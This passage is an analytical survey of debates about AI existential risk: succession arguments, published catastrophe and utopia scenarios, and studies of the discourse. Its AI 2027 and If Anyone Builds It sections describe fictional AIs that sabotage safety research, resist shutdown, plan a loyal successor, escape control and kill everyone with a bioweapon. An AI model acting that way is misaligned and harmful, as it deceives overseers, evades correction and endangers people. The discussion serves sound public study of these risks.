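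Hendrycks wants the government to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research itself. He also recommends Eigenism, the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. On that view, creating a vast population of unconnected AIs could make things worse even if every AI were content, because it would weaken the social fabric.

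Commenters in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's essay, found this alternative troubling because, if connection determines how much people matter, it might justify favouring one's own sex or race. One commenter pointed to a table in the *Eigenism* paper that seems to give a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Another objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, and said that slave owners would have disliked its implications too.

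### Torres's charge against AI safety

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the problem extends beyond a few utilitarians to the field of AI safety. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that the field's ultimate aims, as its founders conceived them, are "broadly pro-extinctionist". According to Torres, the founders counted any failure to reach a utopia of digital posthumans as an existential catastrophe, so an "aligned" superintelligence would be one that brings about this utopia, in which our species has no lasting place.

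In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres distinguishes two routes to that end. Successionists would let newly built AIs displace us. Many other technologists reject this, but hope that people will become posthuman themselves by uploading their minds or merging with machines. Torres accepts that someone could want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans, but considers this implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

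The first part of the charge has some merit, since Bostrom did count permanent stagnation at today's level of technology as a catastrophe. *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of views on the subject, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to found AI safety, doesn't insist on preserving biological humans. He fears losing the complex and valuable things that minds like ours create. But he also described an answer he would take seriously from people who want to speed AI up, which was a prediction that almost any AI would care about other minds for their own sake and would enhance only those humans who asked. Holding out for those conditions shows that he is not indifferent to what happens to people.

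The second part depends on how posthumans would behave. Keeping ordinary humans would take almost none of their resources, as the two million galaxies show, so scarcity alone wouldn't force them to get rid of us. But we would be relying on their goodwill, and species that relied on human goodwill have often fared badly.

### Why the total view may still favour human survival

A misaligned AI would probably not try to make anyone happy. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines an AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI isn't conscious, makes no art, and does science only to make paperclips better. Even people who would welcome happy successors should want to prevent this, so they need to solve much of the same alignment problem as people who want humans to survive.

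One commenter in the forum discussion replied that an AI could pursue its own wellbeing very successfully and still be misaligned if it also did things its makers never intended, such as killing them. That is possible, but developers would need to have given it a goal that tracked real wellbeing, which is already a large part of the problem. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, expect conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones, so they think a galaxy of "zombies" is unlikely. They offer little evidence for this, and unconscious software already does many jobs that once required a conscious person.

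Doubts about AI consciousness weaken the case for the exchange but may not rule it out. If there is a 50% chance that the AIs feel nothing, their future has to be more than twice as good as ours to be worth more in expectation. In the earlier example it was 20 times as good, so the exchange would still look worthwhile unless the chance of consciousness was below 5%. If there were also some chance that the AIs would suffer, the exchange would be harder to justify, perhaps much harder.

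But that example leaves out a third option, in which humans survive and create happy digital minds themselves. If humans kept 0.01% of the resources, this future could have at least 99.99% of the value of a future without humans. Extinction would then add almost no value, and humans would lose the chance to find out first whether the digital minds would be happy. Even a thousand-year delay for research into consciousness would lose only a tiny share of the future's value.

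So utilitarians can consistently want humans to survive and stay in control for now, as commenters on Hendrycks's essay pointed out. They would have to reconsider if they became convinced that humans would waste the future or fill it with suffering and that AIs would do better. Adelstein's argument for a handover rests on roughly this belief. Nobody has good evidence about how humans or AIs would use a galaxy. Bostrom favors caution because extinction would close off every other option, while a surviving humanity could still decide to hand over control later.

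### The case for succession

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues for succession in detail without relying on astronomical numbers. Shiller starts from the common belief that we shouldn't make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves, even if our choice changes who those people will be. He sees no good way to accept this while denying that we should make future generations much better off when we would lose little by doing so.

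Shiller then assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that are like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits. These minds needn't age, hate strangers or want things they can never have. The land, energy and effort that go into raising humans could support better lives if used for artificial minds instead, so he concludes that the "good and decent thing" would be to let artificial children replace biological ones.

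Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation would have fewer human children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to take part or should stop others from having children. He responds to the objection that struggle and imperfection give human lives their depth by saying that artificial lives could have both.

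Shiller's argument doesn't endorse a violent takeover. It also doesn't support building AIs that nobody can control, because its second assumption requires developers to be able to choose an AI's character. Its weak point is the claim that we would lose little by being replaced. Many people want grandchildren, and want their language, religion or country to continue. If they wouldn't give these up voluntarily, humanity wouldn't die out under Shiller's own limits.

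John Danaher takes a milder position in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. His argument for having artificial descendants doesn't require human ones to disappear.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI will succeed humans whether or not we want it to. In *The future of AI*, he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his moral argument that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be wrong. Asked about human extinction, he gave a conditional answer, that it would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best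 it could be. But inevitability wouldn't make succession good, and one can oppose enslaving AIs without wanting humans to die out.

Daniel Faggella, who runs a podcast about what should come after humanity, asks what would make an AI a "worthy successor". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as a successionist who opposes human torment and destruction but is open to AIs replacing humanity as we know it. Elon Musk's position is less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to a larger program. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took this as support for replacing humans, though Musk didn't say that humans should die out.

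Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the idea appeals to people who build AI because, if replacement is good, they needn't feel torn about work that might cause it. This may explain why the idea spreads, but it isn't evidence that Shiller's argument is wrong.

### If human survival matters for its own sake

On the total view, the expected loss from an AI takeover is smaller if the AIs would create something of value. Ord put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10. If AI successors would on average create two-thirds as much value as a human future, the expected loss would fall from 10% of the value of that future to about 3.3%, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics. Someone who values human survival for its own sake would not make this reduction for takeovers that kill everyone, so AI would rank more securely as the greatest risk.

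If what matters is that *humans* continue, preventing pandemics and other causes of extinction would also become a higher priority. MacAskill guessed that preventing extinction might be worth 75% less because another species or an alien civilisation could take our place, but on this view neither would be a substitute.

How far these risks move in a utilitarian's ranking depends on how much human survival is worth. Survival would have to be worth a large share of all the value the future could contain to change the ranking much. Someone who doesn't add up the value of possible lives can put survival first without assuming it is worth that much.

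They would also have to say what they want to survive. A few thousand humans living in a reserve run by AIs would prevent extinction, but most people who care about humanity want it to govern itself. Those who care about the biological species would have to count peaceful changes as dangers too, including Shiller's shrinking generations and mass uploading. For them, even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could end humanity by helping everyone upload their minds.

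## Written scenarios of AI catastrophe and AI utopia

Philosophers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have published many scenarios for humanity's future besides mass uploading. In some, an AI kills everyone with an engineered disease. In others, medicine conquers most illnesses within a decade and people live to 150. The scenarios describe how a catastrophe or a utopia would come about, or what it would be like to live in one.

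### How everyone dies

*The Problem* (2025) is an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the control of superintelligence for two decades. MIRI argues that an AI able to finish long, complicated projects has to keep pursuing its goal when something gets in the way. Developers can't check what goals modern AI systems acquire in training, so a superintelligence would probably have goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials. People need those resources to live and could build a rival AI. A superintelligence would therefore have reasons to get rid of us even without ill will, much as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site.

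MIRI asks readers to picture advanced AI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, but MIRI expects them to need few and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which work and multiply quickly. If self-replicating machinery spread exponentially, its waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

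Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell a story of AI catastrophe in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer it as an illustration rather than a forecast, and MIRI says nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do. In the story, an AI called Sable escapes its maker's control, quietly gathers money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease. People come to depend on AI to cope with the disease, and Sable gains the industry it needs to operate without them. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares discussed the "alien drives" that training might produce.

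*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In one of its two endings, called "race", an AI wins the government's trust, gets an army of robots built, and then kills everyone with a bioweapon. The AI's probes then settle space.

None of these scenarios asks readers to care about 10⁵⁸ future lives, because the victims are the people alive when the catastrophe happens.

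### What goes right

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Amodei infers that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

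He expects this "compressed 21st century" to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan. He also hopes for faster growth in poor countries and stronger democratic institutions. He leaves out space travel because he thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously. He also leaves out mind uploading because he thinks its technical and social obstacles will probably take longer than 5 to 10 years to overcome. Most of the people who benefit in his essay are alive today.

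Amodei doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, since cells grow at their own speed and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. MIRI thinks a superintelligence could find ways around most such delays. If Amodei is right, the same delays would slow a hostile AI that needed to develop new weapons and give people longer to notice, although an AI that hid its aims could wait through the delays.

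Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, makes the transition sound much less dramatic in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He writes that the takeoff has already started, that AI is helping researchers build better AI, and that robots may soon mine, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and suggests that people might begin to colonise space by about 2035. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that people will get richer, adapt, and still love their families and swim in lakes.

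MIRI also expects AI to speed up its own development, and predicts extinction. Altman avoids that ending by making "solve the alignment problem" the first of two steps, but he doesn't explain how. In *Thanks For the Memos*, a blogger welcomes the essay but objects that Altman is trying to convince people that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman was already thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

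Altman and Amodei know the technology well, but they run companies that sell it. Amodei acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the technology's benefits.

The investor Marc Andreessen bases his optimism on free markets more than on any particular invention. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), markets and technology drive each other upward forever, though Fortune (2023) noted that he says almost nothing about centuries of market crashes. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* reports that he thinks the population could grow to 50 billion before we settle other planets. He also expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and calls it "a form of murder" when people die because AI was delayed.

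In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) present the manifesto as a challenge to widespread pessimism about technology. A writer at 404 Media replied that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general. The manifesto also calls preventable deaths caused by slowing AI a form of murder, but it leaves out the people whom a hastily built AI might kill. Bostrom's 2026 timing models count both kinds of death.

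Bostrom's own utopias go much further beyond ordinary life. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as a blissful posthuman addressing a present-day reader as its earlier self. The narrator says that to reach Utopia, people must end ageing, expand their minds and learn to feel far greater happiness, but offers no timetable or roadmap. It speaks for the future selves of people alive now, and for children not yet born and artificial people not yet made, and begs the reader to "help us come into existence". Someone with a simple person-affecting view has a reason to help the future selves but not the others.

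*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) imagines a world where superintelligence has arrived safely and people have used it well. Nobody needs to work for practical reasons, and people can redesign human nature. Bostrom asks what would then give life meaning. Without a good answer, a future that looked successful from outside could be disappointing to live in.

| Scenario | Chain of events | Who benefits or dies | Time span | What is at stake |
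|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An AI escapes, spreads disease and takes over industry | Everyone dies | No fixed date | Living people |
| MIRI | A superintelligence takes the resources people need | Everyone dies | Perhaps months once its machines multiply | Living people |
| *AI 2027*, race | A company keeps using a hostile AI, which gains robots and weapons | Everyone dies | Superintelligence by December 2027, extinction within a few years | Living people, then control of space |
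| Amodei | AI makes research ten times faster | The sick and the poor above all | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Living people |
| Altman | AI and robots help to build more AI and robots | Most people, though many lose their jobs | About 2025 to 2035 | Living people |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Markets and technology drive each other upward | A population of up to 50 billion | None given | Living people, then settlers on other planets |
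| *Letter from Utopia* | People end ageing, expand their minds and raise their happiness | Posthumans, some of them alive today | None given | Living people and possible future beings |
| *Deep Utopia* | Superintelligence has already gone well | People who no longer need to work | None given | The meaning of life in a "solved world" |

Bostrom's letter is the only one of these texts that appeals directly to beings who might never exist. The others would be almost as compelling if there were only a few more generations to come.

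### Existential hope

Existential hope is the counterpart of existential risk. It is the chance of a eucatastrophe, an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may have been eucatastrophes, if they weren't inevitable. Another example would be getting past a "great filter", a stage that very few planets or civilisations survive.

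The safe arrival of superintelligence might also count as a eucatastrophe, which Greaves describes as an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Whether it does depends on how likely it was. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing. If humanity succeeded, expected value would rise from 10 to 100 for someone who had given it a 10% chance of a good future, but only from 90 to 100 for someone who had given it a 90% chance. The pessimist would have witnessed a eucatastrophe, but the optimist would not, because success added 10 and failure would have subtracted 90.

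Cotton-Barratt and Ord also use the idea to avoid an odd result of Bostrom's definition. If we measure ourselves against the best future we could have had, every failure to achieve something wonderful is a catastrophe. A planet where life might have begun but didn't would count as an ongoing catastrophe for billions of years. It is more natural to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe. They think existential hope gives people a reason to prepare the world for whatever comes, as well as to prevent particular disasters.

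### Two endings from one decision

*AI 2027* has two endings, one catastrophic and one more hopeful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-writers developed the scenario by starting from the present and repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the story, OpenBrain uses each AI to help build the next. By September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. A shortage of computers for experiments holds them back, but they still make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. In the race ending, AI passes these milestones in 2027:

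- **March:** it can do the work of the best human programmer in AI research, faster and cheaply.
- **August:** it can do every other intellectual task in AI research too.
- **November:** it is vastly better at AI research than any human.
- **December:** it is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

Agent-4's training rewarded it for completing tasks and for being honest, but outside a narrow range of subjects the training couldn't distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to do research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, with almost no concern for what people want. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

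OpenBrain finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research. Noise should make a system worse, so this suggests Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the research. Other tests show it thinking about deception and takeover, but these tests also give false alarms. Meanwhile, a Chinese company that benefited from a stolen OpenBrain model is only two months behind.

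AI 2027 describes a committee of company and government officials who must decide in October 2027, after a leak to the press, whether to keep using the AI system Agent-4. In the race ending, they keep using it and everyone dies. In the slowdown ending, they return to a less capable system and bring in outside researchers, who switch to AIs whose reasoning people can read and eventually build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. The committee uses its power mostly well, and the public gets rich. China's misaligned AI agrees to cooperate in return for a share of distant space.

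The scenario shows why a careful company might still carry on. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, and stopping could let a rival take the lead. The scenario gives less reason to think that stopping would be enough. The slowdown succeeds only because the researchers then make major breakthroughs and the people who gain control of the world are fairly decent. Rodriguez and Cox describe the story's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

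Kokotajlo's group wrote the race ending without aiming for any particular outcome. They found the hopeful ending harder to write because they had to steer the story towards a good result. This difficulty is weak evidence that good outcomes are less likely, since it also reflects what these writers found natural to imagine.

The dates are less certain than a month-by-month story makes them look. When the story was published, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI with broadly human abilities, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. The final jump in ability takes about a year in the story, but they thought it could plausibly take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A committee with five years would have many more chances to change its mind.

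### Haste, delay and steering

MIRI, Kokotajlo's group, Amodei and Altman all take seriously that AI could surpass human ability within about two decades, and that changes which are very hard to reverse would follow. MIRI and *AI 2027* describe a short period when one mistake could determine the entire outcome. Amodei also describes rapid change, with a century of medical progress in a few years, but Altman describes smooth progress with no obvious moment of decision.

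They disagree much more about speed. MIRI sees haste as the danger and argues that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Andreessen argues that every delay kills people whom AI could have saved. The narrator of Bostrom's letter feels guilty that Utopia didn't come sooner, but also warns that "fools will build fools' paradises" and advises waiting for the wisdom to do it right.

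AI could lead to utopia without a rush to superintelligence. In 2026, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, people in this scenario spend a cautious decade working on alignment and spreading power widely, while growth remains extremely fast. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Many of Amodei's cures could still arrive during that decade if less powerful AI was enough to find them, but people who needed a superintelligence to save them would die before it arrived.

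The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that the argument about speed leaves out a harder problem, because the same knowledge brings both benefits and dangers. He gives the example of AI that designs viruses. Doctors need viruses that can infect human cells and evade the immune system to deliver gene therapies, and a terrorist could want viruses with the same abilities. The makers of Evo 2, a biological model, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, but Nielsen thinks anyone could easily remove that protection by training the model further.

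If Amodei is right about the compressed century, a century's worth of new weapons would also arrive in much less time. Some might surprise even their inventors. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing.

Nielsen doesn't think making AI systems obedient would solve this. We prevent fires with safer building materials, alarms and fire codes, not with matches that won't burn the wrong things. The United States spends more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. He wants superintelligence, if it comes, to increase the "supply of safety" in the same way. Companies already pay for safety when failures hurt their own customers, and airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. They have much less reason to pay when the harm falls on everyone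 else or takes decades to appear.

The comparison with matches is limited because a match can't make plans. Nielsen finds AI takeover plausible, but in *ASI existential risk* (2025) he argues that the more basic danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever used it. People who find a rogue AI implausible may therefore wrongly dismiss the whole risk. In either case, avoiding catastrophe once wouldn't be enough, because he expects every civilisation to face the problem repeatedly. Even AIs that had replaced us would have to worry about their own successors. Nielsen calls himself an optimist but admits that nobody has a full plan, and he warns that the monitoring needed to catch new threats could help a government become authoritarian.

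### Why detail persuades

Every detail in a story is one more thing that has to be true. Suppose the race ending requires seven developments: China steals a model, training produces hostile goals, researchers find only inconclusive evidence, the committee carries on, the government trusts the AI, robots multiply, and the bioweapon works. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all seven would be:

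0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

The story is therefore probably false even though every step is likely, and specifying the months makes it less probable still.

Readers often think a scenario is more likely when it includes more detail. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and asked others about a California earthquake causing such a flood. People gave the earthquake story a higher probability, though any such flood would also be a flood in North America. The earthquake gave them a cause they could picture. A writer who supplies a cause for every event in a scenario can unintentionally make it seem more likely in the same way.

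But a low probability for one story doesn't make its ending improbable. The AI could kill everyone without any theft by China. If 20 separate stories each had a 1% chance and all ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 20%. The chances of stories that end well add up in the same way. MIRI makes this argument when it says that most of the possible "lottery tickets" lose. But lottery tickets have equal chances, and developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. Thorstad made the same objection to counting possible rewards. MIRI therefore has to rely on its separate argument that training goes wrong.

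Leaving out detail can also mislead. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, a critic objected that MIRI claims AI would be deadly whether it improved quickly or slowly, but tells a story in which it improves quickly. The critic thought that if AIs of roughly human ability existed for three years before superintelligence, people could study them and use them for safety research, which would make a takeover about three times less likely.

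A defender replied by comparing AI to a dragon. However slowly it grows, its owners can test their methods only on a dragon too small to burn down the city, and those methods have to work the first time on one that can. The critic answered that some differences don't matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so the defender would have to explain why the methods would fail on a full-grown dragon. The defender then supposed that two dozen things change as the dragon grows. If the owners notice half of them early and foresee half of the rest, they still miss six. The analogy makes the problem easy to understand, but it isn't evidence of how often safety methods that work on weaker AIs will fail on stronger ones.

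The utopian scenarios are vaguest about how AI would come to be aligned. Amodei describes what happens "if everything goes right", *Deep Utopia* starts after everything has gone right, and Altman covers alignment in a single step. Describing what would follow from success or failure doesn't show how likely alignment is. MIRI could accept all of Amodei's medical predictions for an aligned AI and still expect everyone to die, because it thinks nobody knows how to build one. Amodei could agree that a misaligned superintelligence would be deadly but think we will probably avoid building one.

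Scenarios can show that a sequence of events is coherent and which decisions it depends on. Someone who thought a company would switch off an AI that behaved suspiciously might reconsider after reading about the committee, the rival two months behind and the ambiguous tests. Kokotajlo's group compares writing scenarios to the way the American military plays out possible wars over Taiwan without knowing whether one will happen.

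Readers can also check dated predictions later. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that got many things wrong but correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. That is some reason to take his later work seriously, though many people made predictions in 2021 and we hear most about those who did well. Forecasting a superintelligence's behaviour is also much harder than forecasting budgets and trade policy. The group compares it to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

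Writing several scenarios makes it harder to mistake one of them for a forecast. The Centre for Future Generations arranges its scenarios by how fast AI improves and how few organisations control the best systems. In one called "The Plateau", a shortage of data slows progress, and in 2026 models still make mistakes in basic reasoning. AI has advanced much faster than that, so we can discard this version of a plateau, but progress could still stall later for another reason.

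## Studies and critiques of existential-risk writing

Scholars have also studied existential-risk writing itself, including where its ideas came from, how authors frame them and what authors leave out. Close reading works well for these questions, but it can't be used to determine whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

Most of these scholars are critics of the field. Several think that fear of AI comes from the dream of a vast posthuman future. If they are right, we would expect people who explain why they fear AI to mention that future often.

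### Where the ideas came from

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, trace the field to what they call the techno-utopian approach. They find three beliefs behind it:

- transhumanism, which sees value in exploring longer, richer, posthuman ways of living
- total utilitarianism, which tells us to bring about the greatest possible sum of wellbeing
- strong longtermism

Together, these beliefs imply that a technologically advanced future could be enormously valuable, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

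Cremer and Kemp worked from the field's best-known texts rather than a sample. They rely most on Bostrom's early papers, two of which had 1,046 citations combined, and also cite books such as *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. They describe an "ideal type", so an author can fit it without holding all three beliefs, which makes the description hard to test. Ord, for instance, gives several reasons to prevent extinction that don't depend on total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp reply that such reasons support concern about extinction but not strong longtermism. That is fair, but someone who prioritizes AI because it might kill everyone alive may not need strong longtermism.

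In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the movements' hopes explain why companies pursue artificial general intelligence. They also argue that nobody can properly test such an undefined system for safety, and that developers should build AI for specific tasks instead.

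Transhumanism is historically linked to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was later president of the British Eugenics Society. But Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, was a eugenicist too, and his methods still work. An idea's origins are a good reason to check it for old prejudices, such as a belief that some people's lives are worth less than others', but they don't show whether AI is dangerous. The acronym also covers both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to ban it, so belonging to the group can't explain which position a person takes.

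Mollie Gleiberman made a narrower claim in a 2023 study of effective altruism. Gleiberman found that the movement's writers had addressed two audiences from the start. They talked to the public and new recruits mainly about poverty, while the core community discussed a transhumanist agenda that included AI safety. This contradicts the common belief that the movement began with global poverty and later drifted towards AI. Early texts can settle whether the movement discussed AI from the start, but they can't show that its concern about poverty was insincere, because people can care about malaria and AI at the same time.

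### What podcast guests say they fear

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied the reasons people give for their opinions about AI, using the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives. The September 2026 version covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. Conversations usually last two or three hours, so guests have time to explain their views.

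Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's effects and broke each opinion into a chain of claims leading to a conclusion. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their answers and produced the final version. The models also labelled every claim as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgement.

The researchers then paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of 106 pessimistic ones. After they removed pairs from the same person, 9,182 were left, of which 7,526 contained conclusions that couldn't both be true. For each of these 7,526 pairs, they used models to look for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers. On average, 40% of the roots were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts, 11% about values and 4% about definitions. Value judgements made up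 a larger share of the claims, about 17%, than of the roots.

One pair matched Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The models found three root disagreements:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether good AIs could stop rogue ones
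- whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures is any guide when the first failure could be final

Neither man's argument depended on how many people might live in the future, and both treated extinction as unacceptable.

Truong and colleagues catalogued 115 pessimistic and 101 optimistic chains of argument, sorted by the question they address. They didn't report how often guests mentioned the long-run future, but the catalogue makes a count possible.

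| Question | Pessimistic chains | Most common pessimistic argument | Optimistic chains | Most common optimistic argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI improve? | 35 | Technology outpaces human control | 21 | No credible path to superintelligence soon |
| Can people control it? | 35 | A misaligned superintelligence has goals with no place for humans | 29 | AI lacks the drives that evolution gave us |
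| Is the danger AI itself or misuse? | 16 | A few powerful actors use AI to control everyone | 12 | AI is a tool, so the danger is human misuse |
| Will AI protect us or replace us? | 16 | AI makes humans obsolete | 20 | AI helps to solve other existential threats |
| Is it time to act? | 13 | Complacency delays safety work | 19 | Other threats deserve attention first |

Only one of the 115 pessimistic chains includes the loss of a great future, in which humanity might have settled Mars. Three more include the claim that extinction would end all consciousness and therefore all value. Together, these four chains make up less than 4% of the total.

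The distant future appears more often among the optimists. Six of their chains include the claim that AI could carry life, or humanity's legacy, beyond the Earth. In another, a guest uses the distant future as a reason to fear AI less than engineered disease, arguing that an AI that wiped us out would probably have some higher purpose and let the universe go on doing something interesting.

This is the most direct evidence on whether fear of AI depends on astronomical value, and it suggests that people can explain the fear almost entirely without it. But the catalogue groups arguments by cause and effect, so a remark about future generations could be hidden in a chain about loss of control. The models could also have omitted such remarks when they wrote the summaries. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, but they checked the chains against those summaries,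 not the full interviews.

Guests may also leave their values unspoken, since few people need to explain on a podcast why it would be bad if everyone died. The count is therefore little evidence of how someone would choose between preventing a small risk of extinction and curing malaria, the kind of choice where astronomical value matters most.

### Three manifestos

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts from rival camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and DAIR's 2022 research philosophy. They asked what future each author wants, who gains and loses, what role technology plays and how much choice people have.

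| Text | What matters most | Who should act | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Human safety and survival | Governments, together | AI disempowers or kills everyone |
| Andreessen | Growth and abundance | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Stagnation |
| DAIR | Justice for marginalised communities | Those communities, with researchers who pay them for their work | AI deepens existing inequality |

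Oldenburg and Papyshev also find the cosmic future on the optimistic side, where Andreessen's vision includes a possible interstellar civilisation. They describe MIRI's highest goals as safety and survival. Of the three, only DAIR treats the decision not to build a technology as a normal and often valuable choice, whereas MIRI wants to halt superintelligence because it sees an emergency.

The study uses only one text per camp, so it can't show what most people in each camp believe. A manifesto may also leave out values that its authors expect the public to find strange. Gleiberman's finding about two audiences makes this a serious possibility, for podcasts as well as manifestos. MIRI's text does show that someone can make a complete public case against superintelligence by appealing only to the lives of people who exist today.

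Oldenburg and Papyshev mainly criticize all three texts as deterministic, because each predicts a fixed future unless people adopt its remedy. They describe MIRI's account as fatalistic. That word is too strong, since a doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. The criticism works better as a warning about missing options. A reader of MIRI and Andreessen alone might think the only choices are to stop AI or to let it develop freely, though governments could also monitor systems in use and change the rules as they learn.

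### What the academic papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, studied peer-reviewed research instead of manifestos. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items, removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject, and kept 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

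They found a fragmented literature with many bold claims, some of them backed by little evidence. Many authors defined AI by comparing it with people, often through the Turing test or contests such as board games, which makes the relationship look like a rivalry from the start. Others expected AI to become dangerous once it was conscious or self-aware, and one wrote that AI would develop motives when it became aware of its own mortality. Few papers discussed the companies that own the technology, the infrastructure it needs or the politics around it.

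The finding about omissions is useful because a system that takes over has to run on somebody's computers, so it matters who owns them and who could switch them off. But the focus on peer-reviewed papers excluded most of the influential writing. Bareis and colleagues themselves cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The complaint about consciousness, for example, applies to some of the 81 papers, but MIRI's argument requires only an AI that pursues goals effectively, and five of the pessimistic podcast chains describe dangerous AI minds that need not be conscious or resemble ours.

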